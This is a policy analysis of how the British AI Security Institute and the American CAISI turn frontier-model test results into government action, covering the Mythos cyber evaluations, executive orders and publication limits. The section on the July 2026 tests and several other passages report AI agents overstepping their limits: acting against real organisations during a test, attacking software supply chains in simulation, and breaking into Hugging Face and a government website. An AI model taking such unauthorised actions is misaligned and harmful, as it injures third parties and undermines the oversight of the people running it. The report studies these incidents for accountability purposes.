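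The Seoul group would probably agree fastest, since many of its members already work together. But it leaves out China, whose companies make the best models that anyone can download and modify, so a standard without Chinese support would miss much of the market. A fully open process would have more legitimacy but take longer. So far the institutes have mostly taken the small-group approach. In July 2026 their international network, with ten members including Kenya and the European Union, completed its first guidance on best practice in evaluation, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). A standards committee could start from this text, which ten members have already accepted. The EU's AI Office can enforce the AI Act, so it might apply the network's methods to developers well before a formal standard exists.

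After a public call for views on the cyber security of AI, Britain's science department, DSIT, revised its voluntary code, added a guide for organisations that want to adopt it, and planned to turn the result into a global standard. This was DSIT's project rather than AISI's, but AISI could follow the same steps with its own practices.

Standards work also depends on access to models. The Indian Express reported in October 2026 that early access allows AISI to contribute to emerging international safety standards. It also reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought Britain was well placed to help lead work on AI safety guidelines. An institute that had not tested a frontier model for a year would have less to offer a standards committee than the developers' own engineers, who would then write most of the standard.

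Developers release new models every few months, so a standard that takes three years to produce would be out of date on publication if it named particular attacks or pass marks. Institutes would do better to push for standards on how to run and report a test, such as stating how much computing power the model could use and which safeguards were on. These would age more slowly and make it harder for a developer to present a weak test as a strong one.

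### Expensive repairs and delayed launches

Every repair described in the September 2025 accounts let the developer keep selling its product. Some repairs came before a launch, so the institutes changed what customers received. But neither the companies nor the institutes mentioned a postponed launch in those accounts.

Developers do sometimes hold a model back. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that it had paused internal training and held back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its own safety standards. In September, AISI had reported that an earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than OpenAI's previous models. Correcting a fault like that in a model's behaviour may require retraining. AISI's result may have influenced OpenAI's decision, but OpenAI describes its stricter requirements as a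 response to the Hugging Face break-in, which would have been reason enough on its own.

Developers therefore accept some expensive measures, and Anthropic's redesign of its safeguards is the clearest example involving an institute. A redesign takes engineers' time, but it gives the company a stronger product and may reduce the number of patches needed later. A delay loses sales and may let a competitor launch first. Much of the benefit of a delay goes to people who will never know that the model could have harmed them, and *H* in the formula above includes only damage to the company. This reasoning implies that developers would accept cheap repairs more readily than costly ones, and would be most reluctant to delay a launch for the sake of outsiders.

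The public evidence fits this expectation but can't confirm it, because companies describe the repairs they made but not the ones they declined to make. Each year, AISI could publish how many serious faults it reported, how many the developers repaired before launch and how many remained open. These totals wouldn't help attackers. If AISI also sorted the faults by how expensive they were to repair, the pattern would soon be fairly clear.

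The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praised AISI's work but similarly warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when public and company assessments differ. It listed ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment. ITPro reported that Narayan, the AI minister, had told developers a month earlier that they should "not release the system" if they could not adequately control the risks.

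Developers are less likely to dispute a jailbreak, because the tester can show that it works. A finding that a model might deceive its operators is easier to dispute, since the developer can point to its own tests in which the model behaved well. An institute could reduce such disputes by agreeing with the developer before testing on which results would justify delaying release. Several frontier developers already publish safety policies that describe when they would hold a model back, and the institute could design its tests around those conditions. The developer could still ignore a bad result, but it would have to break its own published policy.

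## Turning test results into government policy

A developer can fix its own model, but it can't make hospitals and banks strengthen their defences against other developers' models. To achieve that, an institute has to persuade its own government, which it mostly does in private.

### How a result reaches the people who decide

Institutes share most of their findings in private briefings. In its first two years, the AI Security Institute shared its results mainly inside government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. A briefing can include secret details and reach a minister before a decision, but nobody outside government will know if the minister ignores it.

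An institute's findings reach more readers when it works with security services. In Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025), the minister Baroness Lloyd describes AISI's close work with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The NCSC writes security guidance for British organisations, so a result that changes the guidance can affect companies that have never heard of AISI.

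Legislators tend to get findings second-hand, from ministers and parliamentary researchers. They can demand an explanation from a minister more easily than they can demand a decision. Public reports reach people the institute would never have thought to brief, including regulators with powers of their own, and create a record that outsiders can follow.

One rough way to judge whether a finding changed a decision is to ask whether the official would probably have acted differently if the tests had come out the other way.

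### The TRAINS Taskforce

The American institute's main channel into government was the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it began chairing in November 2024. The founding members included the Defense Department, the NSA, the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories, CISA and the National Institutes of Health. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes the taskforce as a way to carry out President Biden's national security memorandum on AI.

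Each member lends experts, equipment and other resources. Together they design tests, assess risks to national security and attack models to find weaknesses. A small institute can't employ specialists in nuclear weapons, dangerous viruses and military systems, but the laboratories do. Without these specialists, the institute may not be able to tell whether a model's answer to a dangerous question is correct. PNNL (2024), a national laboratory in the north-west of the United States, announced that it had joined a month after the launch.

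In return, the institute can offer its partners early access to models through its agreements with developers. An agency that uses this access has a reason to defend the institute in budget meetings and to take its findings seriously, because it helped produce them. TRAINS survived the change of president and had grown to more than ten agencies by May 2026. This fits the idea that allies protect an institute, but the administration may simply have found the group useful.

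NIST lists the taskforce's members and their tasks but no decision that resulted from their work, though much of that work is presumably secret. The taskforce is therefore good evidence that government officials listen to CAISI, but weak evidence that CAISI has changed what the government does.

An institute's partner agencies can also become its competitors. President Trump's June 2026 order assigned the design of classified tests to three bodies, including the NSA and CISA, both founding members of TRAINS. Agencies that have learned to test frontier models alongside CAISI may need it less. But both agencies also signed CAISI's guidance on training incidents that October, which probably gave the guidance more weight than it would have had from a standards agency alone.

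### Who used the Frontier AI Trends Report

AISI published its first public overview of its results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. It drew on two years of testing and covered hacking, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence over people. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) promised that the findings would "inform policy decisions". Publishing the report also gave researchers and companies the same evidence.

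Parliament quickly took notice of AISI's report. The House of Lords Library, which prepares briefings for members of the upper house, quoted its finding that some of the abilities a model would need to evade human control were improving. In a January 2026 debate on superintelligent AI, a peer referred the House to the report, according to Westminster Brief. These citations helped critics of the government make their case with the government's own evidence, but did not lead directly to any decision.

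The Bank of England made more use of the *Trends Report*. Its Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, had to judge how long restrictions on the most powerful models would protect banks from hackers. In the Bank's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the committee used the *Trends Report* as evidence that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may be only four to eight months behind the best closed models, and that users can often remove the open-weight models' safeguards easily. The committee concluded that restricting access to the closed models may give defenders more time but is unlikely to prevent misuse indefinitely.

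This use passes the check fairly well, because the committee could reasonably have been much more relaxed if open models had trailed by five years. The AI Security Institute (AISI) also measured the gap for hacking alone and found that it was four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. But the committee had other sources that supported the same conclusion, including a warning from the cyber agencies of Britain and its closest intelligence allies, so AISI probably strengthened the conclusion without determining it.

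### The British response to Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, on 7 April 2026. AISI had early access and tested it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Mythos completed 73% of the expert-level challenges. A year earlier, no model could complete any of them. AISI also tested whether Mythos could take over a simulated company network, which requires 32 steps and takes a human expert roughly 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model.

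The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* cautioned that the test network had no defenders watching it and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The tests therefore showed that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access to the network, but did not show whether it could beat well-defended systems.

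The government acted quickly. Narayan, the AI minister, said "We've taken action based on our findings", according to City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat*. The Bank, the Treasury, the NCSC and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, were due to discuss the model the following week. Two ministers, Kendall and Jarvis (2026), then wrote *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders that relied heavily on AISI's tests. Six days later Black (2026), a senior official at the communications regulator, Ofcom, sent operators of essential services a letter titled *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*. In May the financial authorities issued *The Bank, FCA and HM Treasury joint statement on Frontier AI models*.

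| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they wanted | New duty for companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 April | Kendall and Jarvis, for the government | Discussion at board level, basic security certification, use of the NCSC's free warning service | No |
| 21 April | Black, for Ofcom | An assessment of the risks from frontier models, and action on them | No, but operators already had legal security duties |
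| May | Bank of England, FCA and Treasury | Faster repair of software flaws, checks on suppliers, plans for recovery | No, as a footnote made clear |
| July | Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee | Action on the May statement, and a review of recovery plans and key technology suppliers | Not yet, though a consultation on cyber risk was due |

Officials described the same evaluation differently. Kendall and Jarvis called Mythos "substantially more capable" at attack than any model AISI had assessed, while Black called it "incrementally more capable". AISI's results partly supported both descriptions, because the improvement was gradual on the separate challenges and much larger on the simulated network. The ministers also left out the caveat about missing defenders, which the Bank's committee stated clearly in July. The Record, a cyber security news site, reported that security expert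 Bruce Schneier and others thought early claims about Mythos risked overstating the immediate threat.

The ministers also simplified a number in their letter. They wrote that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, compared with eight before. AISI tracks something narrower, the length of the hacking tasks that models can reliably complete. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament that September, Narayan (2026) cited AISI's published estimate from May that this length had doubled every five months since late 2024, with the newest models well ahead of that trend. The difference is small, but an institute has little control over how a minister's office describes its findings.

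The British government would probably have acted to some extent without AISI. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had already summoned the heads of large banks to discuss Mythos, and British officials could have relied on Anthropic's account. But ministers could hardly have sent a letter calling AISI's finding significant if AISI had found the model no better than its predecessors. AISI's tests most likely made the warning quicker and more credible. They changed the advice very little, because Kendall and Jarvis told companies that the right precautions were the same as for ordinary cyberattacks.

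Black's letter is more relevant to an institute without enforcement powers. AISI could not give telecoms operators orders, but Ofcom, which oversees their existing legal duties, used AISI's evaluation to tell them what those duties now required them to consider. Ofcom also promised to check on their progress. An institute can get results this way without a new law, provided that a regulator already has the relevant power and chooses to use it.

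### The July 2026 tests, from the laboratory to Parliament

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI ran 122 attempts at a hacking challenge with seven models, to compare a new simulated network with an older one. The testers gave the AI agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do. In 10 of the attempts, agents went beyond the task and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

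Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so they were not independent events. Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but that isn't an estimate of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, because the filters were off and the testers had set up the task wrongly in some runs, so the agent believed it had no legitimate way to succeed. Some agents went out of bounds even with correct instructions.

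The security team at the AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped the tests within an hour. They found no resulting harm. AISI then warned GitHub, the code-sharing site where agents had been active, and contacted other affected parties. About a week after the discovery, it published a summary with a technical report. AISI admitted in its *Incident Report* (2026) that it had not reconsidered its policy on internet access quickly enough as models improved. It also planned an independent review by METR, a non-profit evaluator.

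The incident was both a discovery about the models and a failure by the people testing them. Narayan emphasised the discovery, telling The Indian Express the day after publication that finding and sharing such behaviour was "exactly what AISI was set up to do". That is a fair account of the discovery, but AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran, and it noticed the problem through general security checks. By publishing promptly, AISI could at least explain the failure before anyone else did.

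Parliament's first formal question was about a different incident, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about it on 4 September. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked which incidents companies had to report and whether voluntary commitments were still enough, but she did not mention AISI's tests.

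Narayan's statement to Parliament three days later covered the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. He warned of a significant risk to public safety if AI abilities outpaced the means of controlling them. He said the government would "consider" whether to clarify or strengthen protections for autonomous systems, through NCSC guidance, a forthcoming statutory code or the framework that organisations use to assess their cyber security. AISI would supply evidence for that work.

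He also pointed to £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological security and the other to build a government team to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The second is relevant, but Narayan described the money as already committed under the Defence Investment Plan and did not attribute it to the tests. Governments rarely put together such a plan in six weeks, so the tests probably didn't cause the spending.

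Even if all 122 runs had gone as intended, the government would still have had to respond to OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents. AISI's own experience may have improved that response, because its staff had complete records of what the agents did and could explain why. But an explanation can also weaken the case for new rules. Narayan told Parliament that existing security practices and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents. This suggests that operators needed to follow current advice, but leaves open whether the law should require them to.

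In October Narayan announced that the government would develop procedures for incidents involving AI agents, including how to contain them and support the people affected, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. This came closer to a policy decision than anything else in the sequence. He also referred to an OpenAI agent's unauthorised access to an Australian government website, so AISI's tests were at most one of several causes of the announcement.

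Financial authorities reacted similarly. The Bank of England's committee decided in September that the summer's incidents reinforced its earlier calls for firms to prepare, according to LBC's *AI hacking incidents heighten risks to financial security, Bank of England warns*. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Financial Stability Board, an international watchdog, warned the G20 countries after incidents at three companies and AISI. The board's chair, Andrew Bailey, is also governor of the Bank of England, which had been studying AISI's results since at least the spring. AISI may therefore have had some indirect influence on the warning, but that summer's news gave central bankers plenty of other reasons to worry.

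The most definite changes were to AISI's own work and did not need anyone else's agreement. Its testers now have to justify internet access each time, and AISI is introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen.

### A mention at the United Nations

In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, the prime minister called AISI "world-leading" and said it worked "hand in glove" with the United States and the leading developers (Burnham, 2026, *PM speech at UNGA*). He argued that Britain needed to go further, and said he would make AI central to its 2027 G20 presidency and seek a single set of global principles and standards covering transparency, access and safe development.

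Burnham used AISI as proof that Britain had the expertise to lead. He cited no test result, and it is hard to think of one that would have changed what he said. The foreign secretary used AISI in much the same way at the Security Council the next day, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and also called for rigorous testing and for governments to be able to see what AI companies are doing.

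The demand for access would help AISI, which had just missed out on testing Mythos 5.1 before its release. That omission is hard to reconcile with the phrase "hand in glove". AISI's officials may have suggested the wording on access, or Burnham's advisers may have read about the problem in the newspapers. The speech did give AISI work to do, and AISI's October statement on best practice was an early attempt to set out what such standards might contain.

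Whether the speech leads to a decision depends heavily on other countries. At the same session, President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Burnham's model was the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, in which governments agreed on principles and each applied them in its own way. Washington might accept that approach more easily than a treaty.

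### When the institute becomes the answer

AISI gives most of its advice privately, so advice that ministers ignored is harder to document than public requests that produced no result. On 8 January 2026, three weeks after the *Trends Report*, peers debated how to keep advanced AI controllable. Hansard (2026) records Baroness Kidron asking for greater autonomy and power for AISI, and Lord Clement-Jones asking for binding legislation in place of advisory powers. Several other peers asked what had happened to the government's promise to regulate.

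The minister, Lord Leong, praised AISI in his answer and said its findings were strengthening real safeguards. He offered no bill, and said that most AI should be regulated at the point of use. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a similar reply to another question about AI legislation on 16 July. In that reply, the minister pointed to a bill on regulation for growth and said AISI gave the government "the best understanding of model capabilities".

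In both exchanges, a minister cited the institute instead of giving the decision peers had asked for. AISI didn't necessarily cause the delay, since the government had other reasons to hesitate. Leong argued that a single AI bill might miss something and that officials needed more evidence first. But an institute that is good at producing evidence makes it easier to keep arguing that more is needed, because there will always be another model to test.

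In the January debate, Baroness Harding argued that AISI's scientists study what models can do, but someone else has to decide what models should be allowed to do. She recommended following the example of Mary Warnock's inquiry of 1982 to 1984, which led to a 14-day limit on research with human embryos. Laboratory results could inform a limit like that, but people would still have to choose it.

An institute could help turn its test results into policy by asking ministers to decide in advance how they would respond to particular results. For example, ministers could agree to review the rules for critical services if a model proved able to defeat a well-defended network. AISI has said it will build simulated networks with active defenders, so it could measure this. Ministers could still back out, but they would have to explain why the result no longer mattered.

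## Keeping a position when political leaders change

AISI and CAISI have both outlasted the leaders who founded them, but CAISI has lost much more. AISI kept its chair, its funding and most of its work through a change of governing party in 2024 and a new prime minister in 2026. CAISI still tests models, but between January 2025 and November 2026 it lost its founding order, its original name, two directors, its leading role in testing for hacking ability and most of its freedom to publish.

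### A new president and a new name

When President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, he ended a legal duty on developers. The order had required companies training models with very large amounts of computing power to notify the government and share their safety test results with the Commerce Department, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The institute's voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not depend on the order and survived, probably because they suited the companies whoever was president.

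Five months later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute, complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. FedScoop nonetheless judged the institute's main role largely unchanged, since its staff would still write guidance, make agreements with developers and test models.

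In his statement, Lutnick tied the old name to regulation and control of speech. Dropping "safety" let him keep a useful technical team while presenting it as a break with Biden. It may also have given him a stake in the centre's success. But the centre might have survived without the new name. FedScoop noted that the administration had kept other Biden policies, such as using federal land for data centres, so it may have been less hostile to its predecessor's work than it sounded.

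About a year later, NIST took "safety" out of the name of its AI Safety Consortium, which had grown to about 280 member organisations, but kept some of the older subjects. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, one of the renamed consortium's six task groups will still study risks and impacts, and another will study the bias and limitations of generative tools.

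### Two directors in three months

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, started as CAISI's director on a Monday in April 2026, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report relayed in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Officials disliked his past at Anthropic.

Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports the Commerce Department's milder account, that it chose someone else while Burns was still completing the hiring process. Both accounts may be true if the department changed its mind because the White House told it to. Either way, Burns lost the job because of the experience that qualified him for it, which is awkward for a centre that has to recruit from a handful of companies.

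His replacement, Chris Fall, was a safer choice. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. In June, after the Commerce Department's export controls had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fall took part in talks with the company about restoring access, according to a Politico report cited in Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* His involvement suggests that the department valued his judgement, but it also put the head of a voluntary testing programme on the government's side of an enforcement dispute. That may have made it harder for developers to see CAISI as separate from the officials who could restrict them.

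Fall resigned on 20 July after three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that, according to a Commerce official, the appointment had always been temporary, and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks. It had not named one by 8 November. In the meantime Arvind Raman, who became head of NIST on 30 June, has run the centre as acting director. The department may have planned Fall's exit, as it claims, but it evidently had not chosen a successor.

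### The order that Trump first refused to sign

On 20 May 2026 the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an order on AI and cyber security the next day. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some guests were already in the air. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) traces the decision to David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his post as Trump's AI adviser in March. Sacks telephoned the president that morning and reportedly told him that people in the industry feared voluntary reviews would become a licensing system.

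Other Trump allies wanted the order or something stronger. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, reportedly wanted Trump to sign it. Days earlier, the activist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had urged the president to make testing compulsory.

Trump signed a revised order privately on 2 June. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes its text as nearly identical to a leaked draft. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable changes. The maximum period of early government access to a model fell from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14. The draft had also told agencies to consult NIST's director directly, while the signed order has them go through the commerce secretary. As a cabinet member, the secretary has more standing than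 NIST's director in a dispute with the Treasury, but this helps CAISI only if he chooses to take up the dispute.

Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted that CAISI had the resources to review every model in the 90-day window, noting that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, about six models would be under review at once with a 90-day window, and about two with a 30-day window. If the testers divided their time evenly, they could spend the same number of hours on each model under either window. The shorter window makes it harder to design a new test after a surprising result, but it doesn't make a review two-thirds less thorough.

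### What Executive Order 14409 left to CAISI

The signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created a category called the "covered frontier model" for models whose hacking abilities pass a threshold set through classified tests. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the group is meant to include operators of critical infrastructure.

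Under the order, a developer can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before the trusted partners get it. Several summaries, including Crowell & Moring's, wrongly count the 30 days back from the public launch. If a company plans to give its partners a model on 1 October and release it to everyone on 1 November, the government's access could begin around 1 September, two months before the public launch. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer could offer three days, or none, without breaking any rule. The order also states that it does not authorise any requirement for a licence or approval before release.

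| Task in the order | Who leads or decides | NIST's part |
|---|---|---|
| Design classified tests of hacking ability | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Consulted, through the commerce secretary |
| Decide what counts as a covered frontier model | NSA director | None named |
| Design the voluntary review | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Consulted, through the commerce secretary |
| Set up a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury, consulting the national cyber director, NSA and CISA | None named |

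The order does not mention CAISI. NIST has input on the design of the tests, but the order does not list it among the bodies the NSA director should consult when making the final decision.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert able to catch mistakes. If the director set the threshold so high that a dangerous model fell below it, the director would also have to notice the error. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

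Those research centres take no money from the developers they would assess, but they work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would probably be more independent of the developers than of the NSA, whose judgement they would be checking. The NSA knows more about hacking than CAISI does, and a secret threshold is harder for a developer to evade. These are reasonable arguments for the NSA's role, but neither is a reason for one official to do both jobs.

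Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the draft order would mostly extend CAISI's existing agreements by adding a layer of coordination. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by the Hindustan Times, said that some administration officials believed the signed order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Tech Policy Press had reported in May that CAISI was forming its own interagency group for classified evaluations, so the centre had probably hoped to lead this work.

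The officials' reading fits the text better on hacking. But the order doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons, and CAISI kept its voluntary agreements, unclassified tests and assessments of foreign models. CAISI also has some role in the new reviews, according to CNA, though the details are not public.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the order relies on existing budgets and leaves it unclear which organisations should do much of the technical work. This may have given CAISI a chance to do that work, since the agencies in charge might need testers who already knew the developers' models. But three days after the order, the president told the NSA's AI Security Center and other security bodies, in a national security memorandum, to work with industry on protecting advanced AI. The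 memorandum's section on AI threats left CAISI out, according to the Hindustan Times.

### What CAISI stopped publishing, and when

The White House had begun to restrict CAISI's public role before Trump signed the order. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described CAISI's May agreements with three more developers as a sharp change from the administration's earlier approach. White House officials then told CAISI to take down its announcement of the agreements while they finished the order.

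By 9 June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the administration put the order into effect. CAISI continued testing internally and working with other agencies. Some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more control over testing. The halt may also have had a sincere security reason, because a detailed public account of what a model can attack might help an attacker choose which model to use.

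The halt soon had at least one exception. The Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model on 16 June, CAISI finished assessing it on 8 July, and NIST published the results on 17 July, more than five weeks after the halt reportedly began. In early November the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) described the centre as having stopped publishing its research. That is broadly right for the period after 17 July, but not for the whole period since early June. In late November the GLM-5.2 assessment was still the item under "News and Updates" on NIST's page for the centre. The halt also didn't cover guidance, such as the October document on training incidents.

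Ted Budd, a Republican senator, may have helped obtain the exception. In a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked them to let CAISI publish as much as possible. Budd accepted the NSA's role but valued CAISI's public reports on Chinese models, including one from 1 May on DeepSeek V4 Pro, because they helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. NIST published the GLM-5.2 assessment three weeks after the letter. The administration may have agreed with Budd, or it may never have meant to stop reports on foreign models.

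NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported strengths as well as weaknesses in a foreign competitor's model. It found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall abilities similar to those of an American model released six months earlier. The model's safeguards allowed help with developing cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models used for comparison. But it appeared to resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested. Publishing such results for Chinese models while withholding them for new American ones still gives readers a lopsided picture, even if each report is fair.

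Officials had linked the halt in reports to carrying out the order, and the main deadline for that work was 1 August. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. CAISI had not resumed regular publication by November, so the officials' explanation fits the summer much better than the autumn.

### The August framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the voluntary review framework on time. The tests and thresholds are classified. The White House also declined to publish the framework itself, which is unclassified, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had seen a draft. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that an official confirmed the administration would discuss the final version with companies the next day but gave no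 details of its contents.

The framework was still secret on 10 September. Neither the government nor the companies have to reveal the results of a review, or even whether one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, volunteered that the company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, asked the White House to release the framework.

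There is less reason to keep the framework secret than the tests. An attacker could learn something from a list of hacking tests, but would gain little from knowing how a company applies for review, which agency handles the application and what happens to the results. Secrecy also favours the three companies that saw the draft, because a smaller developer may not know what the government will expect of it. And it hides how much of the work CAISI does, so Congress can't easily tell whether the centre needs more money for reviews or has little to do with them.

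### The Super Intelligence Force and the move to the White House

CAISI's second renaming followed Trump's September order on "Super Intelligence", which applied across the federal government. NIST's general page on AI, *Super intelligence*, shows changes dated the day after the order. A White House spokeswoman defended the term as reflecting the technology's full promise, according to RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026). Lutnick had used the 2025 renaming to make a point about the centre's purpose, but the new name mainly showed that the centre would follow the president's vocabulary, as the rest of NIST did.

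On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal work on AI. RadarOnline lists three other leaders: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the head of the federal personnel office. None of the four runs the Commerce Department or NIST. In November the Justice Department set up a task force to work with Clayton, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). CAISI now had to compete for attention with more bodies, several of them led by people closer to the president.

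Eight days after Trump's announcement, it was reported that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and work under Kratsios and Cairncross. Former officials told the Associated Press that by early November, CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to the White House.

Some critics see a loss of independence, telling the Associated Press that the White House might alter or soften the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research organisation, objected more broadly that treating model safety as a national security matter encourages secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Because the arrangement is informal, a White House official could also ask for a change to a finding in conversation, which may leave no record for Congress to request later.

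On the more favourable reading, CAISI was already losing influence at the Commerce Department. Officials elsewhere had decided that it would no longer lead hacking tests and could not publish freely. People who work beside the president's advisers can object before such decisions are final. They can also explain a test result to the advisers without waiting for NIST and the department to pass it on.

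So far, the evidence supports the critics' worry about public accountability more than the promised gain in influence. In early November, CAISI had neither a permanent director nor regular publications, and no decision was known to have gone in its favor because of the move. But the arrangement was only weeks old, and any success in private might not be visible. A published assessment that embarrassed an American developer the White House wanted to support would be a clearer sign of independence.

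The move also made CAISI dependent on particular people in the White House. In November Trump removed Cairncross and chose Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to succeed him, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Cairncross had helped restrict CAISI's publications, so Davies might relax the restriction. But CAISI lost one of the two officials who were supposed to bring it closer to decisions.

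### Why AISI kept more of its position

AISI's first political test was easier than CAISI's. The Labour Party won the British election of July 2024, eight months after Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, founded the institute. Labour had promised binding rules for the most powerful models and mostly objected that Sunak's policy did too little. AISI has never had to persuade a prime minister who came to office wanting to undo its founder's AI policy, whereas Trump took office thinking that Biden had done too much.

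When Peter Kyle renamed AISI in 2025, he removed subjects that might have caused trouble with Washington or with critics of content moderation. But AISI continued its research on keeping AI systems under human control, which gave it a purpose beyond the immediate concerns of the security services. Ian Hogarth, who had chaired the original taskforce, was still AISI's chair after Burnham moved it to the Cabinet Office in 2026. The institute also continued to publish when the prime minister changed, releasing its test results for Mythos before the change and an account of its own July incident afterwards.

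*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the British government's role in testing models as more institutionalised than the American one. This is true of the daily work but not of the law, since AISI, like CAISI, has no statutory footing. A British minister could order AISI to stop publishing, much as American officials did with CAISI, and part of the difference may be that no British minister has yet wanted to.

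### Which choices helped

Narrowing their purpose to security probably helped both institutes survive in 2025, because politicians who distrusted AI safety still worried about hackers and weapons. The same choice put CAISI at risk of losing its role a year later, when Mythos made hacking by AI an urgent problem. The NSA and CISA could argue that security was their job, and they had classified knowledge and larger organisations to support the claim. AISI avoided this risk partly because Britain's National Cyber Security Centre used AISI's results without trying to replace it. An institute that adopts a security purpose is less likely to be replaced if it also keeps expertise the security agencies lack, such as knowledge of how models behave when they detect no monitoring.

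Powerful users protect an institute when they need its work and can't easily do it themselves. The Bank of England did not want to test models itself, whereas the NSA and CISA, CAISI's partners in the TRAINS Taskforce, could plausibly do part of CAISI's work. Budd was a more useful ally for the centre's public work because he valued its published reports and did not run a testing programme. CAISI might be better placed if it had more users like him, including banks, hospitals and state governments that would complain if the reports stopped.

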